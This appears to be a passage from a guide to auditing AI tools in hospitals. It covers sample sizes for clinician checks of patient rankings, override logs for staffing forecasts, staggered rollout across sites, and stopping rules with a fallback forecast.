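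The calculation assumes that the clinicians recognise every error. If they catch only 80% of them, the chance of finding none rises to 20% for 100 checks and 0.8% for 300. Small groups need their own samples, because 300 checks will include only about 30 members of a minority group that makes up a tenth of the list. Even if the tool wrongly passed over 5% of that group, the chance of finding none of these errors among the 30 would be 21%.

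Three hundred checks at ten minutes each take 50 hours. The sample should include some high-ranked patients so that the clinicians can't assume everyone in it is low-risk, and the clinicians shouldn't see the scores. Records omit problems that patients never reported, so it would be worth phoning some of the patients in the sample. The list will also miss people who never reached the hospital.

An override log covers the decisions that staff did see. Health Education England advises keeping the first opinion, the AI's output and the final decision. For a staffing forecast, the hospital should also record the reason for any override and the number of patients who came. Suppose managers overrode 40 forecasts and their own numbers were closer to the actual count 28 times. If either number were equally likely to be closer, managers would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. The hospital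 should then find out what the managers knew that the forecast left out. It should also look separately at overrides of high and low forecasts, in case managers question only the high ones, which cost more to staff.

The form should be short, because managers may agree with a recommendation just to avoid writing a paragraph. Optional comments are still useful. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts in a patient record system that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older people with diabetes. Use of the guideline rose by about 5 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but a larger randomised trial found no effect. The researchers then used clinicians' comments to investigate why.

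That disappointment also shows why a hospital needs a comparison with sites that don't use the tool, since an existing trend can look like a benefit in a before/after comparison. A trust with several sites could introduce the dashboard at them in random order and compare waiting times, missed patients and staff overtime. With only two or three sites, the results would be too uncertain to support firm conclusions, so trusts would need to combine their data.

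Finally, the hospital should decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool. It could, for example, suspend a forecast if admissions fall outside the 95% interval on five or more days in a four-week period. A well-calibrated forecast would break this rule by chance in about 1% of such periods, or at least once in about 14% of years. If the forecast had deteriorated so that a quarter of days fell outside the interval, the rule would catch it within a single period 86% of the time. (These figures treat each day as independent. A flu outbreak can cause several misses in a row, so false alarms would be more common in practice.)

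Four weeks is too long to wait if the forecast is obviously failing. The manager on duty should be able to stop using it immediately and tell a named director, who decides whether other sites should stop too. The plan also needs a substitute forecast, such as the average for the same weekday over the past month, which staff should practise using while the dashboard still works.
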